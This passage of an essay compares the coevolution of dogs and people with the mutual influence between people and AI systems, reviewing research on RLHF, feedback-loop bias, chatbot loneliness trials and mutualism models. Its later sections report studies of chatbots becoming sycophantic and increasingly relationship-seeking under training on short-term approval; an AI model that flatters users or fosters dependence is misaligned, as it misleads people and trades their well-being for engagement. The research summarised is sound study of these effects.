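Results elsewhere depend on the prey and the terrain. *Interspecific cooperation in human (Homo sapiens) hunting* (Ruusila and Pesonen, 2004) found that moose hunters in Finland killed more per person with a dog in groups of every size, and that small groups gained most. Koster cites work from the Kalahari, where dogs mainly shorten the chase, and from Central Africa, where they make some small prey more worthwhile to hunt but don't help hunters find it more often. Lupo (2017) reviewed such measurements in response to claims that early dogs fuelled human population growth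 and helped modern humans displace the Neanderthals. Those claims assume that dogs always greatly improve a hunt, and the measurements don't support that assumption.

Hunting is dangerous for the Nicaraguan dogs. About half of all puppies die soon after birth, and 49 per cent of adults die each year, mostly from snakebites or jaguar attacks. The population can still grow despite these losses. At that death rate an adult lives about two more years on average (1 ÷ 0.49), so a female has to raise two pups to adulthood in that time to keep numbers steady. She would need to give birth to at least four, which a single litter can provide. The relationship can therefore benefit dogs as a population even if many of them die young and violently.

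### Customs built around dogs

Dogs have changed much of what people do. Smith (2026), in *Why Anthropologists Should Study Dogs*, cites an estimate that a nomadic shepherd can manage 300 to 400 sheep or goats alone and up to 500 with a dog. People in the Arctic began to travel by dog sledge. The Coast Salish of the Pacific Northwest bred a woolly dog and wove its hair into blankets. In early Japan, dog burials of the Jōmon culture are found in the periods and places in which people hunted forest deer and boar, which suggests that hunters honoured dogs they depended on. Saami women in Norway keep the few breeding females and distribute the puppies among their relatives.

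The most revealing cases are societies that had no dogs until recently. Colonists brought dogs to Tasmania and the Andaman Islands in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Within a few decades dogs outnumbered people in both places, and the islanders hunted with them, named them and breast-fed them. Andaman Islanders may have eaten less shellfish and more wild boar as a result. These customs appeared too quickly for genetic change to explain them, so people can adapt to dogs through learning alone.

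Such introductions can't show whether dogs help people raise more children, because colonists brought violence and new diseases at the same time, and these devastated both populations.

### Pets as cuckoos

Findings about working dogs may not apply to pets. In 1997 the psychologist John Archer argued that pets are social parasites, in the paper *Why Do People Love Their Pets* and a shorter article, *Reigning cats and dogs*.

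1. Natural selection should favour devotion to relatives, mates and partners who give something back.
2. Pets take food, money and time that could go to children or other kin.
3. The known benefits of pets to health and well-being are minor, and nobody has shown that owners have more surviving children.
4. Pets get this care because large eyes, round faces and affectionate behaviour trigger responses that evolved for raising children.

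Archer compares pets to cuckoos, and to a beetle that lives in ant colonies by imitating the signals ants use to recognise one another. He doesn't suppose that dogs intend to deceive anyone. In *Pet keeping*, Archer (2011) adds that an environment can change faster than a species can evolve defences, which would explain why people haven't evolved resistance to the appeal of puppies.

The fourth step resembles the hijacking explanation of the oxytocin findings, which is plausible but doesn't settle whether owners are worse off. The argument therefore depends on the second and third steps, and Archer's evidence for those comes mostly from wealthy modern societies, where few dogs hunt or guard. The cuckoo comparison also exaggerates the likely harm, because hosts can lose a whole brood to a cuckoo chick, while a dog that lives on scraps takes little from its owner.

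*Biology Culture and the Origins of Pet Keeping* (2015) raises a different objection, that people keep pets mostly because they imitate one another, not from instinct. The practice varies greatly between societies and periods, and dog breeds in the United States rise and fall in popularity like fashions. If people learn pet-keeping by imitation, it could spread whether it raised or lowered the number of children they had.

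Some people do seem to have pets instead of children. An article in Scientific American describes people who were unsure about parenthood and whose pets satisfied their need to nurture enough that they decided to remain child-free. Archer's theory predicts such cases. But people who already lean against having children may be more likely to get a dog, in which case a simple comparison of owners and non-owners would exaggerate the dog's effect.

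### Telling mutualism from mild parasitism

Archer calls for a comparison between the descendants of dog owners and non-owners. Researchers would need to make it in a place where people use little contraception and dogs still work. They would have to count both the children who died from bites and infections and those who survived because of extra meat or a timely warning.

A small effect would be very hard to detect. Suppose families raise four children on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and dogs change that by 2 per cent, or 0.08 of a child. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, a study needs roughly

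16 × 2.5² ÷ 0.08² ≈ 15,600 families

with dogs and as many without. An effect that mattered greatly over a thousand generations could therefore escape every field study so far.

Wealth would also confuse the result, since successful hunters may both keep more dogs and raise more children. Snakes and jaguars kill so many Nicaraguan dogs that households are sometimes left without a capable hunting dog, so researchers could get around this problem by following the same families before and after such a loss. The family should get less meat and its children should grow more slowly if the relationship is mutualistic, but the family should do slightly better if the dogs are parasites. Researchers would also need to compare whole camps, because a barking dog warns the neighbours too, and comparing households within one camp would miss that benefit.

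### Mate choice and survival

Control over breeding became a test of domestication in the nineteenth century. According to *Reconsidering domestication from a process archaeology perspective* (Bogaard, Allaby and colleagues, 2021), the French naturalist Isidore Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire took this criterion from the rules of competitions for domesticating exotic species. In the Middle Ages, "domestic" had implied only that an animal lived near people's houses, and the scientific names of the house sparrow and the house mouse still include a form of the word.

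By the nineteenth-century test, many dogs are barely domestic. Free-ranging dogs choose their own mates, as the family trees from Morocco, Italy and Ukraine showed, but they don't control much else. In *High early life mortality in free-ranging dogs is largely influenced by humans* (2016), Manabi Paul and colleagues followed 364 pups in India and found that only 19 per cent lived long enough to breed. People contributed to 63 per cent of the deaths, for example by running pups over, beating them or taking them away. People can therefore shape the next generation without arranging matings, by affecting which pups survive. The Saami do this deliberately when they kill female puppies they have no home for.

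Most pet dogs in the United States live under the opposite arrangement. Their owners give them food, shelter and veterinary care but have them neutered, and many are euthanized. *Similarities and differences between dog–human and human–human relationships* (Turcsán, Ujfalussy and Kerepesi, 2025) found that owners were more satisfied with their dog than with any person except their child. Turcsán and colleagues suggest that one reason may be the owner's full control over the dog's life.

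### Closed registers and flat faces

People have long bred dogs for particular work, but pedigree breeding for shows is recent. Britain held its first formal dog show in 1859, and enthusiasts founded the Kennel Club in 1873 to regulate shows and record pedigrees. Most breed registers later closed, so they accept a puppy only if both its parents are registered. Once its register closes, a breed can lose genetic variants but can hardly gain any.

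The rate of loss depends on the effective population size N, the number of dogs in an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose diversity equally fast. It can be far below the number of living dogs, because a few champions father a large share of the puppies. The fraction of the original diversity left after t generations is

(1 − 1 ÷ 2N)ᵗ.

In 2008, Federico Calboli and colleagues used pedigrees to estimate the effective population sizes of ten British breeds and got values between 40 and 80 for all but two. A breed with an effective population size of 50 would lose about 30 per cent of its genetic diversity in 35 generations, or roughly 140 years.

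The usual measure of inbreeding is the chance that an animal's two copies of a gene are identical because both came from the same ancestor. It is 0.25 for the offspring of a brother and sister whose parents were unrelated. Danika Bannasch and colleagues reported in 2021 that the average across 227 dog breeds was 0.249. They also found that more inbred breeds needed more veterinary care, after allowing for body size.

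Opening a breed register to outside crosses can solve a specific genetic problem. Pedigree Dalmatians all had a genetic fault that predisposes them to bladder stones, and in 1973 the geneticist Robert Schaible crossed one with a pointer to restore the healthy version of the gene. Within a few generations, the descendants looked like ordinary Dalmatians, but the American Kennel Club did not admit them permanently until 2011.

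The health problems of pugs and bulldogs come mostly from the shape that breeders selected, rather than from inbreeding. Shortening the skull crowds the soft tissue of the nose and throat, which can obstruct breathing. In 2022, Dan O'Neill and colleagues analysed British veterinary records and found that pugs' odds of being diagnosed with this obstruction were about 54 times those of other dogs. Katy Evans and Vicki Adams reported in 2010 that more than 80 per cent of litters of Boston terriers, bulldogs and French bulldogs in a British survey were delivered by caesarean section. When a line of dogs depends on surgeons to reproduce, people control whether it continues.

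The gap in lifespan is smaller. In records of more than 580,000 British dogs, Kirsten McMillan and colleagues (2024) found that flat-faced dogs lived a median of 11.2 years, compared with 12.8 for dogs with medium-length faces. Purebred dogs as a whole lived slightly longer than crossbreeds, so the harm is concentrated in certain breeds. Some of these are very popular, including the French bulldog, which became the most commonly registered breed in the United States in 2022.

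Owners' affection does not reliably protect these dogs. Archer thinks their flat, wide-eyed faces prompt parental care, but the flatness also makes it hard for them to breathe. Rowena Packer and colleagues found in 2012 that 58 per cent of owners whose dogs had obstructed airways said their dog had no breathing problem. Many presumably thought the snorting was normal for the breed.

### Numbers and lives

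Dogs have done very well in numbers. "They have hitched themselves to us and followed us all over the world," Jaime Chambers says in *Women influenced coevolution of dogs and humans* (2021), a university press release about the cross-cultural analysis. Chickens are far more numerous, but people slaughter more than 70 billion of them a year.

Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised three strains of chicken on the same feed, one unchanged since 1957, one since 1978 and a commercial strain from 2005. At eight weeks, the oldest strain weighed 0.9 kilograms and the newest 4.2. Leg strength has not increased as much as weight. When Toby Knowles and colleagues assessed 51,000 British broilers in 2008, at an average age of 40 days, 28 per cent walked poorly and 3 per cent could hardly walk at all. Parent birds bred for such growth become too heavy to breed well if they eat as much as they want,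 so farmers have to ration their feed, which leaves the birds hungry.

Selection for meat increased the number of chickens while making many of their lives worse. Conversely, a neutered pet dog may live comfortably for 14 years and leave no descendants.

### Whether animals chose domestication

In *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992), the science writer Stephen Budiansky argued that animals chose domestication, in the sense that some adaptable species survived better beside people than in the wild. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in 1627, but there are now about 1.5 billion cattle. Budiansky concluded that critics were wrong to see domestication as a human crime against nature.

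But Budiansky, like Rindos, uses "chose" figuratively, and the survival of cattle as a species doesn't justify the treatment of any particular cow.

Some writers have proposed that people and domestic animals have an unspoken contract, in which the animals give food or work and receive protection. In *The Idea of the Domesticated Animal Contract* (1997), the philosopher Clare Palmer objected that the parties to a contract must understand its terms and agree to them freely, which animals cannot do. Later generations also cannot withdraw, because breeding has changed their bodies and behaviour so much that many could not live without people. Talk of a contract therefore makes an imposed relationship seem voluntary.

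A defender might reply that the contract is hypothetical and covers only what animals would accept if they could understand it. That version avoids the problem of consent but needs an alternative to compare the animal's life with. Without the poultry industry a broiler chicken would never have existed, so the alternative is not a free life in the forest. The contract permits almost anything if any life better than nothing is fair, but much of modern farming violates it if the terms have to be good.

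### Trust, domination and companionship

The anthropologist Tim Ingold traced animals' loss of freedom to the shift from hunting to herding. In *From Trust to Domination* (1994), he argued that many hunter-gatherers regard game animals as partners who offer themselves to hunters who treat them well. Ingold calls this relationship trust, because the hunter depends on the animal but leaves it free to act. A herder may care for his animals just as much, but he decides where they go and when they die, which Ingold calls domination. On this account, domestication replaced an existing relationship between people and animals with a different one.

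Ingold explains well how care and control can go together, but his account of hunting is more doubtful. The anthropologist John Knight objected in 2012 that a hunter usually meets an animal once, to kill it, whereas a herder knows his animals for years and has far more chance to build trust. The animals' side of the supposed partnership also exists mainly in the hunters' beliefs.

Dogs don't fit the sequence well, since they lived with hunters for thousands of years before anyone kept herds. A Nuaulu hunter who leaves an injured dog to die has the power that Ingold attributes to herders, while street dogs in farming countries choose their own mates. How much control people have over dogs seems to depend more on whether they confine the dogs and manage their breeding than on whether they hunt or herd.

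Donna Haraway, a historian and theorist of science, argues in *The Companion Species Manifesto* (2003) that dogs and people made each other what they are, through both biology and shared history. She rejects the search for a point at which one side took charge. Her main example is training for agility, a sport in which a handler guides a dog around an obstacle course. The handler sets the goal but has to learn what the particular dog notices and enjoys, and a pair that fails to adjust to each other will run badly. Haraway also objects to treating dogs as furry children, because doing so ignores what dogs are like.

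Haraway's account describes how dogs and people adjust to each other within a lifetime better than talk of masters or contracts does. It doesn't show that they share power, and she doesn't claim that they do. An agility dog can refuse a jump, but its handler decides whether it competes, whether it breeds and when a vet should end its life. Zipporah Weisberg argued in 2009 that Haraway's later book *When Species Meet* makes domination, including the use of animals in laboratories, sound too much like partnership.

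## How people and AI systems already change each other

People and AI systems also adjust to each other, over months and years instead of generations. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, describe this as a feedback loop. People's choices become training data for an AI system, the system influences what people choose next, and those choices become data for the next round of training. Their main examples are recommenders, the systems that suggest videos, products, routes and social-media posts.

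The second half of the loop is easier to measure. Pedreschi and colleagues describe an experiment on Twitter in which some users saw posts in reverse chronological order and others saw a personalised timeline. The personalised timeline gave political messages a much larger audience, and mainstream right-wing parties gained more from this than left-wing ones did.

To follow the whole loop, researchers would need to know what the system recommended, how people reacted, and how the company then retrained it. Platforms rarely release such data, so the few studies of the complete loop rely on mathematical models and simulations. One study simulated a system that sends police to the districts where it predicts the most crime. Officers find more crime in those districts because they patrol them more, their reports go back into the system, and its predictions drift away from the real pattern of crime.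 *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) adds that experiments on platforms are hard to control because users in different groups interact with one another. Nobody has tested the full oxytocin loop proposed between dogs and their owners either.

### Training a chatbot on approval

Chatbots go through a version of this loop when companies train them on people's preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

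1. The chatbot writes two replies to the same message, and a person picks the better one.
2. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices and give each reply a score.
3. The company adjusts the chatbot so that it produces higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.
4. People use the new version, and their ratings of it can help to train the next.

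A slight preference can have a large effect in step 3. Suppose people choose a flattering reply over an equally good plain one 55 times out of 100. In the usual statistical model of such choices, the flattering reply's score is higher by

ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.20.

If nothing else affects the scores, full training changes the odds of a flattering reply to

new odds = old odds × exp(0.20 ÷ β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the odds grow about 7.4-fold, so a chatbot that used to flatter half the time would do it 88 per cent of the time. Real companies train for other things too, so this is an illustration of the mechanism and not an estimate for any product.

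*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the general case of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the facts or good judgement are against it. The paper proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are over-represented among high-scoring ones, and traces the problem to the human choices in step 1.

It is less clear how strongly people prefer flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of human preferences and found that the preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The data therefore push chatbots towards flattery only in some situations.

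In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabelled chatbots, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. The affirming chatbot was the favourite of 54.6 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say its advice was the most objective.

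Companies can also reverse the change. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to serve people's well-being, notes that OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its chatbot too flattering.

### Learning a system's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a small bias from people to an AI system and then to other people. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces in each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad. They then trained an image-recognition system on the answers and showed its judgements to 50 new people.

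| Who judged the faces | Share judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| AI trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New people, before working with the AI | 49.9% |
| The same people, first 50 trials with the AI | 50.7% |
| The same people, last 50 trials with the AI | 61.4% |

On each trial, the new participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The rise from 50.7 to 61.4 per cent therefore came from learning to see the faces as sadder, not from simply copying the AI.

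The AI exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias towards "sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it labelled every set "sad". That is a reasonable strategy for a system rewarded for accuracy, because always giving the more common answer is right most often when the pictures don't help predict the answers.

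The effect did not appear when people replaced the AI in the chain. A group that studied the first group's answers called 54.8 per cent of the sets sad, and the people who then saw that group's answers showed no significant change. Part of the difference comes from what people believe about AI. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the AI's answers came from another person, the participants still became more biased, but by the end they called only 55.3 per cent of the sets sad. People also changed their answer 33 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 11 per cent when a person did.

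In another experiment, participants picked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. Glickman and Sharot then showed them pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. White men appeared in 85 per cent of the pictures. Participants chose a white man 32.4 per cent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2 per cent of the time afterwards. There was no such rise in a control group that looked at abstract patterns.

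These experiments are good evidence that people absorb a system's errors, but they didn't test a closed loop, because nobody trained a new AI on the answers of the people the first one had biased. Glickman and Sharot also don't know how long the effect lasts.

### Skill and speech

The same process can make people better at a task. In a third experiment, 120 people estimated the percentage of dots moving right in a cloud of dots. They worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one, and a biased one that guessed about 25 points too high. With the accurate algorithm, the average error in people's own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased one, they overestimated by an average of 2.7 points, up from 0.6. Both effects were larger in follow-up groups of 50 that worked with only one algorithm for longer. Error fell by 3.6 points with the accurate algorithm, and the average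 overestimate reached 5.0 points with the biased one.

The accurate and biased algorithms had equally strong effects relative to where people started, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. If people generally underestimate how much a biased system affects them, asking users whether an AI has changed their judgement won't reveal much.

Judging dots is a narrow skill, though, and people had to make their own estimate every time. We can't tell from this result what happens to someone who hands over the whole task, such as a student who stops writing first drafts.

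AI may also be changing how people speak. The computing magazine Communications of the ACM reports that phrases chatbots and predictive text often produce, such as "let me check and get back to you", increasingly appear in daily conversation. This is plausible, but people used such phrases long before chatbots. To attribute the change to AI, researchers would have to compare recordings from before and after chatbots became common, and preferably also compare heavy users with light ones.

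### Trials of chatbots and loneliness

Researchers at MIT and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran one of the first large trials of how regular conversation with a chatbot affects people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

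On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain either change. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and were more emotionally dependent on it. The team allowed for how lonely people had been at the start, but someone whose month went badly for other reasons might have talked to the chatbot more.

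The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more informative, but still imperfect. After the team adjusted for time spent, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though these advantages faded among heavy users. But people with a voice chatbot also talked to it for longer, so time spent was partly a result of the group they were in, and adjusting for it can distort the comparison.

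Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of an open language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

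At the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Yet people with a friendlier version felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and more of them wanted AI companionship in future. About 23 per cent of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the friendlier versions produced one extra such case for every 23 people. After a month, the friendlier versions had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health.

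Companies usually collect training ratings after single conversations, when a friendly manner is most appealing, so the ratings overstate how much people will like that manner later. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on short-term approval could explain the trend, but so could a deliberate decision to make chatbots friendlier.

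A chatbot's memory of the user mostly had no effect in Kirk's trial. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave 992 people five daily conversations about relationships and found that how close they felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated contact than on whether it knew anything about them.

Whether people are attached to chatbots depends on how strictly one defines attachment. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*, reports on a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence falls short of showing true attachment or addiction. The dispute over hand-raised wolves was also about the difference between a bond and true attachment.

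### Compared with what?

Researchers can test how chatbots affect people by randomly assigning some to talk to a chatbot and others to do something else. Nobody can make that comparison for the first people who lived with dogs, because we can't observe how they would have fared without them.

The University of British Columbia's statement *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which first-year students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting another student they didn't know, or writing a one-sentence diary entry each day. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared chatting with a chatbot for 21 days to playing word games for the same period. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked regular ChatGPT users to give up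 all AI assistants for either two weeks or one day.

| Alternative to the chatbot | People in the trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Daily diary sentence (UBC) | 296, in three groups | The chatbot improved mood but not loneliness |
| Texting an unfamiliar student (UBC) | The same 296 | Texting reduced loneliness and the chatbot did not |
| Word games (*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*) | 183 | No overall difference in loneliness or relationships |
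| Two weeks without AI assistants (Zhao and colleagues) | 625 | People without AI were less lonely and saw more people |

The chatbot in the UBC trial expressed more empathy than the students did. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people also need to give support, and a chatbot never needs any. The trial didn't test this explanation directly. The students also had plenty of company nearby, and the team thinks chatbots might do more for isolated older people.

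Participants in the study by Zhao and colleagues became slightly less lonely when they stopped using AI, and the reduction was still there two weeks after they had gone back to it. This is the most surprising result, because 84 per cent of them had used AI mainly for productivity. Many said that without AI they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given it. However, the participants knew they were giving something up, and may have made a special effort to fill the time.

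AI can also change how people feel about their friends without changing how often they see them. In the main study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either discussed personal problems with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks or had no chatbot. People with the affirming chatbot spent as much time with others as before, but they rated their satisfaction with real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which explained part of the difference. This comparison shows the effect of affirmation, not of AI as a whole, because both groups used a chatbot.

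AI systems may also change how people judge each other. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a paper on mental health, summarises experiments that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. In the experiments, flattering replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and made them trust the AI more.

Some systems do help. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, a well-being app, with 486 students over six weeks. Students given the app did very slightly better than a control group on loneliness and sense of belonging (standardised effects of 0.03 and 0.04). *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a combined analysis of 32 randomised trials, in which conversational AI reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in the short term but had no significant long-term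 effect. Most of the trials followed people for eight weeks or less.

Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship with AI was associated with less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. But the study was observational, and almost two-thirds of the users did not take the second survey, a loss the researchers could correct for only statistically.

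### Which uses researchers have studied

Most of these trials concern conversation and advice, but people also use AI to do whole tasks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Coevolution*, sorted 218 works by how much people delegate to AI.

| Phase | What the person does | What the AI does | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Does the work and judges the answers | Answers questions | 61 |
| Assistant | Checks and combines the parts | Drafts the parts | 67 |
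| Executor | Supervises | Carries out a whole task | 33 |
| Organisation | Sets the rules | Coordinates many other AI agents | 30 |

The four counts add up to 191, so the collection evidently includes works outside the phases or not yet sorted. Two-thirds of these 191 works belong to the first two phases, in which people still do or check most of the work. Li and colleagues describe the last phase as forward-looking and, separately from their count, propose making human development a goal of the relationship. The count measures researchers' attention, not the size of any effect. Still, it suggests that we know least about how people change when they delegate most, which is also when they practice the task least.

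### Learning in people, selection by firms

Lord and colleagues' term "codevelopment" describes these changes better than "coevolution", which does not apply in the strict sense. The people in these trials learned new habits, expectations and judgements. If such habits spread from person to person, they become part of a culture, as hunting with dogs did in Tasmania. No study here looked for genetic change in people, and none had reason to, because chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years, a small part of one human generation.

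AI systems change lastingly when a company trains a model, then decides whether to release it, withdraw it or build the next one from it. In the trials with memory, the chatbot received a summary of earlier conversations, but the underlying model stayed the same. Much of the pressure for change comes from users, through their ratings and their choice of products, but the company decides which ratings count. OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering updates was more like a breeder's decision than like wolves adapting to life near a camp.

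There is strong evidence that people change AI systems and that AI systems change people, although no study has tracked both effects through repeated rounds of retraining. Whether people benefit has to be shown separately for each use. An accurate algorithm improved people's own judgement and a biased one made it worse, through the same learning process. Students who used the well-being app benefited a little, while those who used the supportive chatbot were no less lonely than those who kept a diary.

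Continued use is poor evidence that a chatbot benefits people. Companies gain when people come back, so a trait that brings them back can persist from one version to the next whether or not it does them any good. Nearly a quarter of the people in Kirk's trial wanted more of an AI they were enjoying less, and a company that judged satisfaction by return visits would have counted them as satisfied.

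## Mathematical models of when mutual dependence lasts

Trials of chatbots have lasted weeks or months, too short to show whether a relationship that helps both sides will continue to do so. Biologists have the same difficulty with pairs of species and often turn to mathematical models. Two papers from 2026 apply such models to people and AI.

### How mutualisms break down

Yucca moths pollinate yucca flowers and lay their eggs in them, and the larvae eat some of the seeds. Some moth lineages have stopped pollinating but still lay their eggs, so the plant loses seeds and gets nothing in return. Biologists call this cheating. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* defines cheating strictly, as a change that both raises the cheater's fitness above the average for its own kind and lowers its partner's fitness below the average for the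 partner's kind. By that standard, a lazy guard dog is a cheat only if it leaves more pups than the average dog and its owners raise fewer children than the average owner.

An organism can protect itself by treating good and bad partners differently. Legumes feed carbon to root bacteria that supply them with nitrogen, and they can direct the carbon to the bacteria that supply the most. Biologists distinguish partner choice, which happens before two individuals interact, from sanctions, which punish a bad partner afterwards. People have used both on canids. Aboriginal Australians chose which dingo pups in a litter to keep, and the Yarralin poisoned mature dingoes that would not leave the camp.

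Jäger, Schurr and Allhoff (2025), in *From friend to foe and back*, modelled how discrimination in a host species evolves together with the help its partner gives. In their model,

share of possible interactions that take place = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α × β)),

where β is what the host gains or loses from one interaction and α is its ability to discriminate. If α is 0, good and bad partners alike get half the possible interactions. If α is 2, a partner with a β of 1 gets 88 per cent of them and a partner with a β of −1 gets 12 per cent. But discrimination costs the host something, so selection favours it only when it makes enough difference.

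Evolution in this model ends in one of two stable states, a mutualism in which hosts discriminate well among partners or an antagonism in which they hardly discriminate. If the fitness that hosts lose by discriminating slowly increases, the mutualism survives up to a threshold and then collapses. Reducing that loss again does not restore the mutualism, because a partner gains little by helping hosts that treat all partners alike.

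A mutualism can also end without cheating, when one side stops needing the other. *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown* lists living independently as one way microbes may leave a partnership with plants. Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) observed a partner become independent in the laboratory and reported it in *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*. They used two strains of *E. coli*, one unable to make the amino acid isoleucine and the other unable to make methionine, so each needed the amino acid the other released. They exposed 48 mixed populations to salt and 48 to a toxic chemical.

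Nearly all the populations shrank towards extinction, but 37 of those in salt and 41 of those in the chemical recovered. In every population that recovered, only the strain that had been unable to make isoleucine survived, and it had evolved the ability to make its own. It had not needed to adapt to the salt or the chemical, since a self-sufficient ancestor of both strains could already tolerate them. The two strains had been vulnerable because they depended on each other.

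### The Red King

Even a lasting mutualism can divide its benefits unequally. *The Red King Effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003) found that the slower-evolving species in a mutualism may get the larger share. When species are in conflict, biologists have long thought that fast evolution is an advantage. The University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship, slowest-evolving species gains upper hand* (2002) gives the example of a predator that has to keep up with its prey. This is usually called the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

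The model is a game in which each member of a species either holds out for the larger share or gives way. The first number in each cell is the payoff to species 1.

| | Species 2 gives way | Species 2 holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Species 1 holds out | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Species 1 gives way | k, k | 1, 2 |

Within each species, the more successful behaviour spreads faster if the species evolves faster. If most members of both species hold out at first, nearly everyone gets nothing. The faster-evolving species starts to give way sooner, and the slower one then does best by continuing to hold out. In a book chapter with the same main title, Bergstrom and Lachmann explain that slow evolution "ties the hands" of a species, much as a negotiator who can't back down may get better terms.

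Speed has the opposite effect if both species start by giving way, because the faster one is then the first to hold out. The value of k determines which situation is more common. Take the extreme case in which species 1 hardly changes while species 2 adapts to it. If a share x of species 1 holds out, members of species 2 do better by giving way when

x + k × (1 − x) > 2 × (1 − x), or x > (2 − k) ÷ (3 − k).

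If x is equally likely to start anywhere from 0 to 1, the slow species ends up with the larger share in a fraction 1 ÷ (3 − k) of cases. That is 67 per cent when k is 1.5 and 40 per cent when k is 0.5. The slow species gets the larger share in more than half of cases only when k is above 1.

Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* that the game is a true mutualism only when k is below 1, because otherwise one side would rather both gave way than accept the smaller share. They also added mutation and chance, which occasionally move a pair of species from one division of the benefits to the other. Over a long enough period, this reversed the result.

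| Value of k | Which species does better at first | Which does better in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The faster | The slower |
| 1.5 | The slower | The faster |

The effect of faster evolution also depends on its cause. In the long run, a larger population or stronger selection can change which species does better, whereas shorter generations or a higher mutation rate make practically no difference. For populations of 50, the long run begins after roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations, and in large populations under strong selection it may never arrive in practice. In *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, Gao, Li and Wang (2015) found that rewards, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can also switch the advantage from one species to the other.

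We don't know which of these results would apply to dogs and people, because nobody has measured anything like k for them and dogs have lived with us for at most about 800 human generations. So we can't conclude that people benefited more than dogs just because human generations are longer.

The Red King effect is no more reassuring about AI. In the four-week chatbot trials, people changed their habits and expectations while the underlying model stayed the same. Over that period people were the faster partner, and so the one more likely to give way, even though human genes change far more slowly than AI models do.

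### Helpfulness as insurance

The Red King model assumes that both sides are better off together. In 1863, the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) examined whether natural selection would make his prediction true.

According to these models, mutual dependence isn't enough for helpfulness to spread among AI systems. A system that helps people uses up resources. If those people support all AI systems equally, its competitors get the same support without using those resources. Helpfulness can spread only if people direct their support to the systems that help them.

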